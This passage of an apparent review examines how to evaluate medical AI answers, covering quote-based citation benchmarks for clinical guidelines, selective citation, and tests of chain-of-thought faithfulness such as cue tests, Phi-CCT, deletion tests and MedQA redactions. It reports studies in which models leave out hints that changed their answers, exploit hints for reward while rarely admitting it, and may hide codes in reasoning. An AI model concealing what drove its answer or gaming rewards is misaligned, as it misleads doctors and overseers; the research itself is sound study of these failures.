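Web search almost eliminated dead links, but about three statements in ten still had no support, partly because GPT-4 with search listed no source in over 20% of its answers. About 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions were fully supported, compared with about 30% for the Reddit questions, which are more open-ended and may start from a false premise.

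GPT-4 was fairly reliable as a judge. Three doctors assessed 284 pairs of statements and sources, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88.0% of the time, while the doctors agreed with each other 85.2% of the time. Doctors also reviewed 110 pairs from GPT-4 with search that the judge had marked as unsupported, and agreed with it on 105. All five models are now long out of date, so the rates are of historical interest.

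Wu and colleagues treated a whole web page as a source, so a statement could count as supported because of one sentence deep in a long page.

### Fourteen models and four guidelines

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang set a harder task. Each claim had to come with a short verbatim quote that established it, so that the reader would not need to open the source. The sources were the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards of care and three American Heart Association guidelines, on cardiovascular disease prevention (2019), high blood pressure (2025) and cholesterol (2026).

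GPT-4o mini wrote 222 questions from 74 subsections of these guidelines. For each subsection, it wrote a factual question, a short patient case, and a question about how to discuss the options with a patient. DeepSeek V4 Flash picked the relevant guideline sections once for each question, and all fourteen models received the same sections, so differences between the models do not come from retrieval. Each model was instructed to answer in two or three sentences, with a quote after each claim. Eleven of the models ran at a high reasoning setting.

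Zhang then passed every answer through successive filters:

1. DeepSeek V4 Flash picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim.
2. A claim stays in if a citation follows it. A citation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
3. Software checks that the quote occurs in the cited section, allowing for differences in formatting and for an ellipsis.
4. DeepSeek V4 Flash, now acting as judge, sees only the question, the claim and its quotes. It decides whether the quotes support every point of the claim, some points or none, or contradict it.

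The table gives the percentage of each model's claims left after each filter. For the last column, Zhang looked for better quotes in the same sections.

| Model | Citation | Verbatim quote | At least partial support | Full support | Full support with better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
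| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

The six models not shown scored between 21.1% and 66.8% on full support. Most of the weakest models' claims failed early in the evaluation. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, where they count only for the last claim.

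Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quote to 645 of its 658 claims. The quotes fully supported 244 of those claims, partly supported 399, did not support 2 and contradicted none. When support was partial, the claim usually contained a detail that the quote lacked. In one answer, Opus 5 advised counselling a pregnant patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote covered the drug, dose and purpose, but not the starting week.

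Such additions account for 347 of the 401 shortfalls. In another 40, the claim was firmer than the guideline, such as "should" in place of "may consider", and in 9 it covered a wider group of patients. These two kinds are rarer but probably more dangerous than a missing starting week, because they change what the guideline recommends or for whom.

Most of the missing details were in the sections that Opus 5 had read. DeepSeek V4 Flash searched those sections for passages that would establish the whole claim, and software confirmed the wording. It found such passages for 316 of the 345 partly supported claims whose only problem was an added detail. Adding these to the 244 fully supported claims raises the share of the 658 claims with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. So Opus 5 mostly wrote claims that the guidelines support but quoted too little of the text to show it. The 85.1% figure is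 less secure than the 37.1% figure because DeepSeek V4 Flash both found the extra passages and judged them sufficient. Readers of the original answer would not have seen those passages either.

The prompt partly explains the incomplete support, because it asked for a short quote. When Zhang asked instead for a quote that supports every point of the claim, full support rose to 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.6% for GPT-5 mini. Opus 5 also writes long sentences, which need more evidence. But even among claims of fewer than 25 words, its quotes fully supported 59.3%, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.4.

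GPT-5 mini leads Opus 5 by 41 percentage points on full support, but by less than 8 with the better quotes. The choice between them for a hospital tool would therefore depend on whether the tool can find missing quotes itself. Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2% in two repeat runs, both above its headline figure, while GPT-5 mini stayed between 78.3% and 81.8% across runs.

Two of the study's authors checked the judge by labelling 70 pairs of claims and quotes without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it on 91% and 89% of the pairs, and with each other on 91%. Whenever the judge found full support, both annotators did too. In most disagreements, the judge found partial support and the annotator found full support. Of the 30 pairs that the judge called partly supported, one annotator considered 4 fully supported and the other 5, so the judge may be a little strict. If the same proportion applied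 to Opus 5, its score would be around 45% to 47%, although 30 pairs is a small sample for that estimate.

Other judges gave different percentages. With Grok 4.3 as judge, the share of quoted claims with full support was 29.6% instead of 37.8% for Opus 5, and 65.9% instead of 79.0% for GPT-5 mini. The large gap between the two models is therefore more reliable than either model's percentage. The questions also favoured the models, since each came from a passage in the guidelines. Doctors will ask about things the guidelines do not cover, and Zhang expects performance could be lower on those questions.

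### When a supported answer is still bad advice

*When fluency outpaces provenance* treats whether a source is adequate for what the reader intends to do as a separate question from whether it exists and whether it supports the claim. Adequacy depends on things like the source's age, the type of study and the patients it covers. None of the scores above measures adequacy.

A model can accurately quote a guideline that has since been replaced. *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine* describes a small test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly cited guidelines from 2021 and 2022, and GPT-4o cited ones from 2022 and 2023. DeepSeek-R1 cited the most recent sources, but one of its references was fabricated. Checking whether the cited sources support the claims would catch the fabricated reference but not the outdated guidelines. Software could flag old documents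 by their date, but a recent guideline can also be wrong, and only other evidence can show that.

Selective citation is harder to detect. Suppose ten equally good trials have tested a drug, and four favour it while six go against it. A system that reads only the four favourable trials can write a report in which every citation supports its claim but the overall conclusion is the opposite of what the ten trials show together.

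*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how the order of search results affects the evidence a model reads, using 200 questions from medical systematic reviews. The reviews contained 3,169 studies, each scored from −1 to 1 for the direction and strength of its evidence. Two language models searched the same set of studies for four rounds, with supporting studies placed first in one condition and opposing studies first in another. Changing the order alone moved the average score of the studies the models read by 0.24.

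The researchers also tried to correct for the bias. Their method predicts the score of every available study, including those the model never opened. It then adjusts the average of these predictions using the prediction errors on the studies the model did read, giving more weight to studies the model was unlikely to choose. Compared with simply averaging the studies read, this reduced the effect of the order by 39% but the error in the overall estimate by only 9%. The method also requires a complete list of the available studies and a record of how likely the model was to pick each one, which a developer might have but a doctor reading the finished report does not.

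Commercial products can also give one-sided answers. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them with leading questions on debated topics, and counted an answer as one-sided if it did not include points both for and against. By this measure, 54.7% of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, as were 94.8% of those from Copilot's equivalent. The measure ignores the balance of the evidence, so it would penalise a one-sided answer even to a question with only one good answer. The questions were not medical, and the rates may be quite different for questions about drug doses.

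Even current and balanced evidence may not fit the patient. Suppose the 78-year-old from the apixaban case also takes ketoconazole. An answer could state that the patient meets one of the three criteria and that the label's dose for such patients is 5 mg. Both statements are true, and the attached rule and chart fully support them. But the dose is wrong, because the label calls for half that dose in people who take both drugs. A support score covers only what the answer contains, so leaving out the interaction doesn't lower it. A doctor has to know about the interaction already or look beyond the quotes to notice the omission.

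## Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A justification can omit what influenced the model's answer, just as it can omit a drug interaction. The apixaban system did not mention that the family doctor's remark had influenced its answer, and comparing its claims with the label could not have revealed this. Researchers look for such omissions by changing the question or the model's own reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

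### What faithfulness means

Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. This doesn't depend on whether the explanation is plausible to the reader or factually correct. If a model misapplies the dosing rule on a drug label and accurately reports how it applied the rule, its justification is faithful even though the dose is wrong.

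Under this definition, clinicians cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Nor is an explanation shown to be faithful when people make better decisions with it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random words of the input when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with these highlights, because the sensible-looking ones accompany right answers, but the highlights don't show how the system reached those answers.

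Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the computation and loses information. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and to say when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two senses in which researchers use the word "faithful". In the explanatory sense, a justification is faithful if it reflects how the model decided, including which factors influenced the answer. In the causal sense, reasoning is faithful if the model's answer depends on the reasoning it wrote beforehand.

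Whether the written reasoning affected the answer is a separate question from whether it correctly reports the cause. Suppose the family doctor's remark leads the model to write that the patient is frail and likely to bleed, and that sentence leads it to the low dose. The written reasoning helped produce the answer, but the hospital doctor still doesn't learn that the idea came from the family doctor's remark. Another model might settle on the low dose as soon as it reads the letter, then correctly write that it followed the family doctor, even though writing this had no effect on the answer.

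### Adding a cue

In a cue test, an AI system answers the same question twice, first without a cue and then with one that points to a different answer. Among the cases where the system switches to that answer, the score is the share in which its justification acknowledges the cue.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) made this design well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased the prompt, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the positions of the correct answers formed a pattern. The models' answers followed the bias while their chains of thought gave other reasons, according to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, points out that this result rules out only the naive view that the question shapes the reasoning and the reasoning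 alone determines the answer.

Those models are now outdated, as are the ones Chen and colleagues tested in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), but the later study set the pattern for current work. It tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. According to the summary in *Lie to Me*, Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that admitted it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is honest. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised acknowledgement rates modestly before they levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

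*Lie to Me* repeated the test in early 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. Models switched answers after a hint in 10,276 cases that the study could assess. The rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

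DeepSeek-R1's rate in this study was nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found, and one likely reason is that the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. Young (2026) isolated that difference in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* by scoring the same 10,276 responses in several ways, including searching for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and using Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint.

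| Hint | Keyword search | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor believes this is the answer | 96.8% | 53.9% |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 67.9% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question contains the answer | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 87.7% | 79.4% |
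| All five | 74.4% | 69.7% |

The overall rates are close, but the two methods differ by 43 points on the professor hint, the one most like a colleague's remark. A model can mention that hint without admitting that it relied on it, for example by noting the professor's view, claiming to work the problem out independently and then agreeing with the professor. A third method, which used a panel of three other models to judge responses that had no keyword match, gave 82.6% overall. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under this method but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4's judgments. Nobody checked a sample by hand, so the study doesn't show which method is right.

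A doctor may also see much less than these judges did. Many products hide or shorten the chain of thought, so a doctor may miss an acknowledgement that appears only there. When *Lie to Me* searched the chains of thought and final answers separately for keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Keywords are a crude measure, though, and a final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short.

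Good advice may be the kind of influence least likely to appear in a system's stated reasons. *Lie to Me* cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If clinical questions followed the same pattern, a system would often present a specialist's sound suggestion as its own conclusion.

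### Comparing influence with mentions

The basic cue test counts only cases where the answer changed, so a model that repeats its whole input in every justification mentions every cue and scores 100%. Such justifications are useless because they don't distinguish what affected the answer from what didn't.

Siegel and colleagues close this loophole by also counting the cases in which the added detail made no difference. For each pair of questions, influence is 1 if the detail changes the answer and 0 if not. Mention is 1 if the justification contains the detail and 0 if not. Their measure, the phi-Correlational Counterfactual Test, is the correlation between the two:

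Phi-CCT = Corr(influence, mention)

The score is 1 when the model mentions exactly the details that changed its answer, and 0 when the details it mentions are unrelated to which ones influenced the answer. A negative score means the model tends to mention the wrong details.

In a hypothetical test, a researcher makes 100 pairs of referral letters by adding a remark to one copy of each letter. The remark changes the model's answer in 20 pairs. The model mentions the remark in 5 of those 20 pairs and in 4 of the other 80.

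| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Answer unchanged | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

For a table like this, the correlation is the difference between the two diagonal products, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals:

(5 × 76 − 15 × 4) / √(20 × 80 × 9 × 91) = 320 / 1,145 ≈ 0.28

The basic cue test would give this model 5/20, or 25%. If the model mentioned the remark every time, that score would rise to 100%, but the "not mentioned" column would be empty, so the correlation's numerator would be 20 × 0 − 0 × 80 = 0. The denominator would also be zero, which strictly leaves the correlation undefined. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) counts it as zero and also builds a training reward on the measure. A model that mentioned the remark at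 random in half of all cases would also score zero, because 10 × 40 − 10 × 40 = 0. Siegel and colleagues prove more generally that a model cannot score above zero if its mentions are statistically independent of influence.

Siegel and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into everyday reasoning questions. In one, an older man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the model has to decide whether the text implies that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave a 99.8% probability that the text left this open. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave a 93.8% probability that the text implied the man was outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the colour. A human reader would not have suspected the added word, and the researchers could detect its effect only by rerunning the question.

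The correlation is also flawed, because it falls when flips are rare, even if the model mentions details at the same rates. Suppose the model in the table still mentions 25% of the details that matter and 5% of those that don't, but only 1.4% of the details change its answer, as happened with Qwen on one of the datasets. Its score drops from 0.28 to about 0.1. Siegel and colleagues therefore offer a second measure that doesn't depend on how common flips are. It measures how well a model balances leaving out details that matter against mentioning details that don't, as its explanations get shorter or longer.

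Matching words is also a shallow way to check whether an explanation mentions something. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), which introduced the forerunner of Phi-CCT, acknowledges that its test misses synonyms and would not penalise an illogical explanation with the right pattern of words. A justification that dismisses the family doctor's remark as irrelevant would count as mentioning it.

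### Deleting or corrupting the reasoning

Unlike cue tests, which change the question, deletion tests change the model's chain of thought to find out whether the answer depends on it. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic developed four versions of the deletion test and ran them on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

In the first test, researchers stopped the model after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer from what it had written so far. If the model gives the same answer with none of the reasoning, one sentence of it or all of it, it probably chose that answer before writing the reasoning.

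In another test, a second model inserted a mistake into one sentence of the original model's reasoning, and the original model continued from there. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% and picked the wrong option, so it was using its written steps.

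The table gives results for four of the eight sets. The two middle columns show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the points where the researchers cut the text or inserted the mistake.

| Questions | Changed after cutting | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28%, 43% |
| Logic from a civil service exam (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42%, 43% |
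| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 12% | 21% | 68%, 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | 96%, 96% |

On easy science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer however its reasoning was altered. Its algebra answers depended much more on the reasoning. On logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so a model can depend on its reasoning without benefiting much from it.

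Lanham and colleagues used the other two versions to test for hidden uses of the text. A chain of thought might help only by giving the model more computation before it answers, so they replaced the text with rows of dots. Accuracy didn't rise. The exact wording might also carry a code that people cannot read, so they had a model paraphrase the reasoning. Accuracy stayed about the same, which makes such a code unlikely for that model.

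A low score on a deletion test is hard to interpret. If a doctor already knows that the label dose is 5 mg, crossing out a line of the doctor's explanation won't change the prescription, but the explanation may still be true. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the decision isn't necessarily unfaithful. They also found that a 13-billion-parameter model's answers depended on its reasoning more than a 175-billion-parameter model's did on seven of the eight sets, perhaps because the larger model could answer more questions without it. A later replication study, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, examined whether that pattern holds for language models in general. The worry, as its title suggests, is that the measure may reflect a model's accuracy rather than its faithfulness.

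Newer results have the same problem. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by removing single steps from their written reasoning. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, removing a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, it changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, with medical exam questions the exception. The paper calls the general-purpose models' reasoning "decorative" and attributes o4-mini's greater dependence on its steps to reinforcement learning. But some of the tasks, such as deciding whether a short text is positive or negative, hardly need written steps, and the models differ in much more than their training method. The low figures show that the text wasn't necessary for the answer, but not whether it was a true account of how the model reached it.

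### Predicting the answer to a changed question

A faithful justification should also help readers predict the model's answers in other cases. If the stated reason for a reduced dose is the patient's weight, a reader should expect a different answer for a heavier patient. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) based a test on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

A model first answers a question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then pick a similar case from the same real dataset that differs in one or two characteristics, such as age. Another model, the predictor, is given the original question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer for the new case, once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then answers the new question, and the researchers check which predictions were right.

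The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, so the score is 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. They reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

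Any plausible explanation might help a predictor, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were slightly better. The GPT-5 family scored 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones, and the advantage in the other families was between 1.7 and 3.0 points. This small advantage is the best sign in the study that models can report something about themselves that an outsider cannot infer. But most of the predictive value came from reasons that another model could supply without any information about how the answer arose. If a system's explanations help a doctor anticipate its behaviour, that may be mainly because capable models tend to judge cases alike.

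Some explanations made prediction worse. In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it carried straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to carry straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, although under that principle it should have carried straight on again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

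The scores also varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on a diabetes dataset. Part of the shortfall comes from models answering the same question differently on different runs, rather than from their explanations. Mayne and colleagues estimate that this randomness would limit even a perfect predictor to 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%. All the questions had two possible answers and most came from tables of data, so the results may not apply to a free-text answer about a complicated patient.

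### The dispute over cue tests

Many researchers take low scores on cue tests as a warning against treating a chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 recent medical AI papers that used chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model. The paper challenges that assumption. Critics accept that models often leave out the cue but dispute what this implies.

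Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a justification that omits some influences on the answer may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model's computation is spread across a whole network, so any short account of it must leave some of it out. A doctor who explains a prescription doesn't list every influence on the decision either, but the reasons given may still be real.

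Zaman and Srivastava used mediation analysis to test whether reasoning that omits a cue can still affect the answer. The method splits the cue's effect into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through the written reasoning. To illustrate with invented numbers for the apixaban case, suppose the model gives the 2.5 mg dose a probability of 0.10 without the remark. If the researchers add the remark to the letter but make the model use the reasoning it wrote without the remark, the probability is 0.25, so the direct effect is 0.15. If they remove the remark but insert the reasoning the model wrote with the remark present, the probability is 0.50, so the indirect effect is 0.40.

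In the experiments, three small models answered general-knowledge and school science questions with a professor's suggestion as the cue. The cue's indirect effect, through the written reasoning, was reliably above zero for every model and set of questions, even though the reasoning never named the professor. The reasoning therefore helped produce the answers. When the cue was metadata that gave away the answer, most of the effect was generally direct, bypassing the written reasoning.

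These results establish faithfulness in the causal sense, but they don't address the concern behind the cue test, which is about faithfulness in the explanatory sense. If the remark prompts a paragraph about frailty, and that paragraph leads to the low dose, mediation analysis shows that the reasoning affected the dose, but the hospital doctor still doesn't learn where the idea came from. Whether that omission matters depends on what the reader needs to know, and here the source matters a great deal.

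Zaman and Srivastava also argue that omissions reflect limited space. They generated 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one in a batch of 16 would acknowledge the professor. The chance was close to 90% for one model, Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the other two small models. The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that acknowledged the cue in only 13% of its responses, independently each time, would reach 89% over 16 attempts. A doctor normally sees only one response. The researchers reply that chance alone would not explain why extra attempts barely helped with other kinds of cue, but extra attempts would also barely help if a model almost never mentioned those cues.

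Errors by Zaman and Srivastava's automatic judge add to the doubt. Human labels showed that only 36% of the responses it marked as acknowledging the cue did so, and that it found only 31% of the true acknowledgements. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their deletion tests using only responses that contained none of the cue's words, and the conclusions held. That check doesn't resolve the doubt about the result on repeated attempts, which depends on counting acknowledgements correctly.

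METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raises a different objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It argues that the usual cues are so simple that a model can use them without written reasoning. METR gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues that took some work to decipher, such as a riddle in an email. It counted a model's reasoning as faithful if the reasoning acknowledged the clue or showed the main steps of working it out. Of the 21,272 runs in which the models needed written reasoning to use the clue, only three plausibly failed this standard.

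That is reassuring about complicated hidden reasoning, which is METR's main concern. It is not very reassuring about a remark that a patient would do better on the low dose, which a model can use without deciphering anything. Under METR's stricter standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. METR's automatic detector caught 99.3% of clue use from the chain of thought, but it had an advantage that a clinician lacks. A correct answer to an impossibly hard problem looks suspicious if no real solution precedes it, whereas a few sentences can make either dose of apixaban look reasonable.

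Mayne and colleagues expect cue tests to stop working as models improve, because the tests count only changed answers and a model that ignores the cue won't change its answer. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time until a prompt encouraged it to use them. Such a prompt creates another problem, because it may also make the model more willing to mention the clues. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly notes that, in tests that alter prompts, even asking for an explanation can change how well a model performs. But cues still change some models' answers. In *Lie to Me*, hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model. The models that Lopez and colleagues tested on hospital cases ranged from barely to strongly affected by a clinician's mistaken reasoning.

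If all these tests measured one property, they should at least agree on whether larger models have more of it. They don't:

- In the deletion tests by Lanham and colleagues, the largest model usually depended less on its reasoning than a mid-sized one.
- Siegel and colleagues compared 75 models and found that larger ones mentioned influential words more selectively.
- *Lie to Me* found almost no relation between size and acknowledging a hint.
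- Mayne and colleagues found that explanations became more useful for prediction with size among small models, with no clear trend among the leading commercial ones.
- Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, also used prediction tests and found no advantage for larger models before special training.
- *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models propose small edits that would change their own answers, and larger models were much better at it.

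The studies used different models and questions, which may explain some of the disagreement. But the tests would also give different results on a single model. The next table applies them to three invented systems that all recommend 2.5 mg of apixaban.

| What happens | Cue test | Deletion test | Prediction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remark prompts a paragraph about frailty, which leads to the low dose; the output never mentions the remark | Fails | Passes | Misleads about the same letter without the remark |
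| The remark settles the dose at once, and the output then says so | Passes | Fails | Helps |
| The patient is 82, the model applies the label's rule at once and cites it afterwards; the remark has no effect | Does not count | Fails | Helps |

The result of a prediction test also depends on which changes the researchers try. The paragraph about frailty might correctly predict the system's answer for a sturdier patient, so it would score well on a test that varied only age and weight. The test would reveal the remark's influence only if the researchers also removed the remark. Mayne and colleagues warn that their score is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. Cue tests, too, cover only the influences that researchers decide to add.

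## Faithfulness in medical answers and in citations

Even without an added cue, a patient's case contains many details that could sway a model, and the model's justification mentions only some of them. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) removed such details one at a time to test whether the ones a model mentions are the ones that affect its answer.

### Removing findings from exam questions

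Matton and colleagues picked 30 questions, each describing a patient, from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, such as the patient's vital signs, and rewrote the question once per concept, leaving that concept out. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered each version 50 times and explained their answers.

This gives two numbers for each concept. The causal effect is how much the distribution of answers shifts when the concept is missing, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. The mention rate is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two:

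Faithfulness = Corr(causal effect, mention rate)

Like Phi-CCT, this score gives no credit to a model that mentions everything, but it uses clinical details instead of random adjectives. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The 90% intervals extend about 0.3 in each direction, so the ranking is uncertain. All three scores are probably above 0 and well below 1.

One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses fluids and meals. The models had to choose the best long-term treatment. The table gives the causal effect and mention rate of three concepts.

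| Concept | Claude: effect | Claude: mentions | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival ("alert and oriented") | 0.32 | 0% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% | 0.02 | 44% |

Claude never mentioned the patient's mental status, although removing it changed the answers more than removing any other detail. Her alertness may be a good reason to prefer one treatment over another, but a doctor who read the explanation would think the answer was based on her blood pressure and her refusals.

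The method can also underestimate a detail's role. If two findings point to the same diagnosis, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used both. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not always handle correlated concepts. Rewriting a question creates a different problem because prompts that look nearly identical to people can get different answers, as *From Plausible to Actionable* points out.

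A single score also doesn't distinguish between kinds of unfaithfulness. On a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored highest (0.75), but its explanations tended to hide social bias. GPT-4o scored 0.56, partly because its explanations didn't mention that it was declining to choose when a question referred to someone's social identity. A hospital that picked the model with the better score might get the more harmful omissions.

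### Prompting and training

In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) used the same measure to study choices that a hospital or developer can control. They tested three models on 20 MedQA questions.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, then answer; no worked examples | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| The same with ten worked examples | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
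| Answer, then explain | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Write the reasoning, then deduce the answer from it in a separate step | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Hide key details until the model asks for them | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

Twenty questions are too few to establish McMillan and colleagues' conclusion that prompting strongly influences faithfulness. Of the 18 combinations of model and prompt they tried on MedQA, 16 have intervals that include zero, and no prompt was best for all three models. The effect of training is also uncertain. Instruction-tuned Llama models, which have had further training to follow requests, scored 0.22 and 0.29, while the versions without it scored 0.08 and 0.02. McMillan and colleagues suggest that the tuned models may simply write clearer explanations and cope better with edited questions.

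The results suggest that accuracy is not a reliable sign of faithfulness. With no worked examples, GPT-4.1 mini answered 92% of the questions correctly and had the lowest faithfulness score, while Llama 3 8B answered 44% correctly and had the highest. Accuracy also depended on whether the explanation came before or after the answer. With three worked examples, GPT-4.1 mini got 94% right when it reasoned first and 79% when it had to answer first and explain afterwards, as a busy doctor might well ask it to do.

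### Redactions, hints and readers' trust

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports three tests of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, commercial models that people were already using for medical advice. All three tests used the same 100 MedQA questions.

In the redaction test, a model gave up to five reasoning steps and copied a phrase from the question to go with each. The researchers blacked out one phrase at a time and asked the question again. Only 10% to 12% of the redactions changed the answer, which Afolabi and colleagues take as a sign that the stated steps often did not determine it. This may be too harsh. In their own example, they redacted "recurrent bacterial infections" from a baby's case, but the next sentence still mentioned several hospital stays for bacterial infections, so the model could keep relying on the finding it had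 cited.

They also report that redactions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this compares rates from groups of very different sizes. For ChatGPT-5, an average of 31% of redactions corrected a wrong answer and 5% spoiled a right one. The model had 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, so the gains amount to about 2.5 questions and the losses to 4.6. Accuracy fell for all three models, from 92% to 90% for ChatGPT-5, from 89% to 84% for Gemini and from 86% to 78% for Claude. (The main text puts Claude's drop at 1 point, but the 8 points in the appendix fit the other figures.)

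The second test was meant to bias the models with three worked examples in which the correct answer was always B. The examples had almost no effect, so there was no influence for the models' explanations to include. The third test added a plain statement that a particular option was correct.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Explanations that mention the wrong hint |
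|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 0% |

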